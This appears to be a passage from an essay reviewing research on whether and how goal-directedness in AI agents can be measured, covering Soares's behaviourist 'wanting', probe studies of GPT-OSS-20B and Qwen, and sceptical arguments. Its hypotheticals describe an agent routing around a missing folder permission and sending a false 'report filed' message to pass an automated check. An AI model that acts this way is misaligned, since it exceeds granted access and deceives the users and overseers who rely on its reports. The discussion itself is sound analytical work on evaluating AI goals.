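In all these tests, the researchers supplied the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly poorly. Copies of the same model behaved similarly. Asking models what they prefer is not a reliable way to find their goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between language models' measured preferences and what they would act to obtain, though it did not cover the most advanced models of the time.

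### Wanting without feeling

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed in 2023 that a system "wants" an outcome, in what he calls the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. They could say so without claiming to know what was going on inside it.

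In this sense, wanting comes in degrees, and a missing permission is a problem for the software agent to the extent that the agent keeps finding ways around it.

Soares argues that being able to complete long, difficult tasks and wanting things in this sense are nearly the same thing. No plan written in advance can cover every surprise, so a system that still succeeds must notice each new obstacle and aim again at the same target. He adds that this target need not be the one its developers trained it to reach. Similarly, human evolution favoured wants that led to more surviving offspring, yet people invented contraception.

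Critics replied that language models already meet this definition in a harmless way. A model asked to achieve X will suggest ways round obstacles to X, and will do the same for Y if the user asks for Y instead, so the user can change what the model "wants". Arguments that AI is dangerous usually concern targets that people cannot see or change, so the critics accused Soares of moving from one meaning of "want" to another.

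They also doubted that long projects require long-term wants. Suppose a person reviews an AI system's work every hour for six months and rewards whatever looks promising. The project might succeed even if the system aims only at the next hour's approval. A defender of Soares answered that a system still wants things in the behaviourist sense even if people can easily redirect it, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate matter.

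This reply keeps the definition but weakens its implications. If we know only that an agent will get around obstacles to filing a report, we don't know whether it will stop when the user says the report is no longer needed. We can find out by changing the instruction halfway through the task. The rest is hard to measure. In the discussion, one critic offered a bet that AI systems would write good novels by the end of 2025 while remaining about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, and others objected that nobody had said how to tell whether a system was tool-like.

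### Looking for the goal inside

When a system misses its target, we can't tell from its persistence whether it was aiming somewhere else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied both the moves and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it navigated grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid didn't significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

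When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. An observer who assumed that the model's only goal was to reach the square would have to treat these detours as random errors.

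Next, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to decode the model's internal map of the grid from its activations. The decoded maps got 75 per cent of the squares right and usually put the goal in roughly the right place. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The model may often have been heading efficiently for the wrong place, like Poole and Mackworth's robot, which went to where its target used to be.

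Some of that agreement must be luck, because two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to a goal. Reading a map from the model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, and the model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence that something inside a model guides what it does. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list reads the same backwards. They found 122 attention heads, parts of the network that fetch information from earlier text, whose output reflects the next job on the list.

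To test this, they copied the heads' output into a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. When the output came from the end of the previous line of code, before the model had started the job, the answers matched what it went on to do about 60 per cent of the time. When it came from three words or symbols before the start, they matched over 90 per cent of the time. They also copied the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, and the model then wrote C++ code for the same job up to 96 per cent of the time. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures may be too high. Even so, the same internal state led to different code that did the same job, which is close to what Nagel meant by reaching one end by different routes.

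The model keeps this information in more than these heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 heads from attending to the instructions, the model could still do most of the jobs, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works out what remains. It does not seem to form an aim and hold on to it. If the software agent works like this, part of its goal is in the user's message, and deleting the message might delete the goal. Models of this size also didn't reliably recover from unexpected obstacles, so they had an internal sign of a goal without much wanting in Soares's sense.

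### The case that there is nothing objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", whether researchers look at behaviour or inside the system. Their case against behavioural measures relies on situations in which the measures fail, and on the difficulty of saying exactly which goal a mouse has.

In one example, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every path does equally badly, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 whether the mouse is searching hard or wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the score is again 0 because the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as evidence about goals. The mouse could still show what it was after if someone put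 cheese in the grid.

A third case has two mice competing for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become too large to carry out. That is a serious practical difficulty for measuring the goal-directedness of agents that interact with people or with one another. But it doesn't show that their goal-directedness is a matter of opinion, any more than our inability to calculate next month's weather shows that the weather is.

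One argument against looking for goals inside a system is that different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A second argument is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might learn to look for yellow things, and it would count as seeking cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese.

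The third argument is based on an experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then used a classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks to give a reliable result, the classifier did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, but it may only show that goals are hard to detect from raw weights. We could probably tell the networks apart by giving each one some examples to sort, and their weights make them sort differently.

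The results from Qwen weaken these arguments but don't answer them all. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a state that they could read and use to change the model's behaviour, so a search inside a system can succeed. But they had to look for the right heads in that model, and they knew in advance what its goals were supposed to be. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), an attempt to detect agents without such help, notes that inferring rewards from behaviour normally requires a record in which someone has already marked the agent's observations and actions.

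Rajcic and Søgaard accept that scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They also recommend putting AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents to see how the systems' behaviour develops. Researchers could then observe whether a system persists, or respects norms, without first deciding what its goals are. They admit that a simulation helps only if it resembles the situations in which people will use the system, and that those situations may change.

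### Is a good fit a fact?

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework someone used to describe it. An obvious reply is that this fit can also be a fact, since the observer chooses the framework but not how well the system fits it.

The toy anteater's score of 0.19 supports this reply. Once we fix the goal, the variables and the method, the toy fits the goal to that degree whether or not anyone calculates the score. The score is relative to those three things, as a train's speed is relative to the track, but it doesn't depend on an observer.

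The reply doesn't establish that the goal belongs to the system. A good fit is weak evidence that a system has a particular goal if other goals fit its behaviour as well or better. The goal of "doing exactly what it does" fits every predictable system perfectly, and a goal the researchers had not used fitted the agent on the cliff better than the one they had used.

We can learn more by testing a system under many different assumptions. Orseau and colleagues found that allowing agents to change goals reversed the classification of a triangle that turned from one balloon to another, but made little difference for the other triangles. The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is classified as an agent under either assumption, and the one that runs in circles as a device. We can therefore measure how much a classification depends on our assumptions. A classification that stays the same under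 every reasonable change is better evidence about the system than a high score under one set of assumptions, although someone still has to decide which changes are reasonable.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how researchers who already know an AI system's utility function could infer its beliefs from how it responds to changes in its situation. In its example, an agent chooses between two medical treatments, and the point at which it switches between them shows how effective it believes each one is. If the agent also cared about the treatments' prices, the same switch would imply different beliefs.

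### Which predictions survive?

If goals depend on a frame, many predictions about AI systems would be unaffected, because they don't require a single correct goal. For example, a user can check the claim that an agent tries another route in eight out of ten cases when it lacks permission to write to a folder, because the claim is about what the agent does. A user can also check whether an agent stops when its user cancels the task, or gives up more often as the task gets longer. Similarly, copying the output of certain attention heads will make Qwen write the same operation in C++ whether or not we call that output a goal.

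We can also rely on a prediction that mentions a goal, as long as every goal that fits the evidence leads to the same prediction. Suppose three goals fit everything the software agent has done so far: getting the report into the folder, getting the user to believe it is there, and passing an automatic check. While the agent has permission and the check works, all three predict that it will file the report, so we can rely on that prediction without knowing which goal is the right one.

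Suppose the agent lacks permission and the check accepts a message saying that the report is in the folder. We would expect an agent with the first goal to ask for access, but an agent with either of the other two might send a false message. We can't tell which to expect from a high score on past tasks, because an agent with any of the three goals would have earned it. We would have to set up that situation safely and observe the agent, or find an internal state that distinguishes the goals and show that changing it changes what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal can predict behaviour well in one set of situations and fail in another, so even a good result would not guarantee accurate predictions in every new case.

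A general ranking of AI systems by how goal-directed they are is harder to defend, because the order might change with the tasks, the variables or the program around each model. Everitt and colleagues found a fairly stable order in tasks with blocks, but they think researchers would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields to establish that goal-directedness is a general property.

We can't tell from any of these predictions whether giving the agent permission would benefit it, because whatever it does also fits the reversed description, in which it wants the report kept out of the folder and chooses badly.
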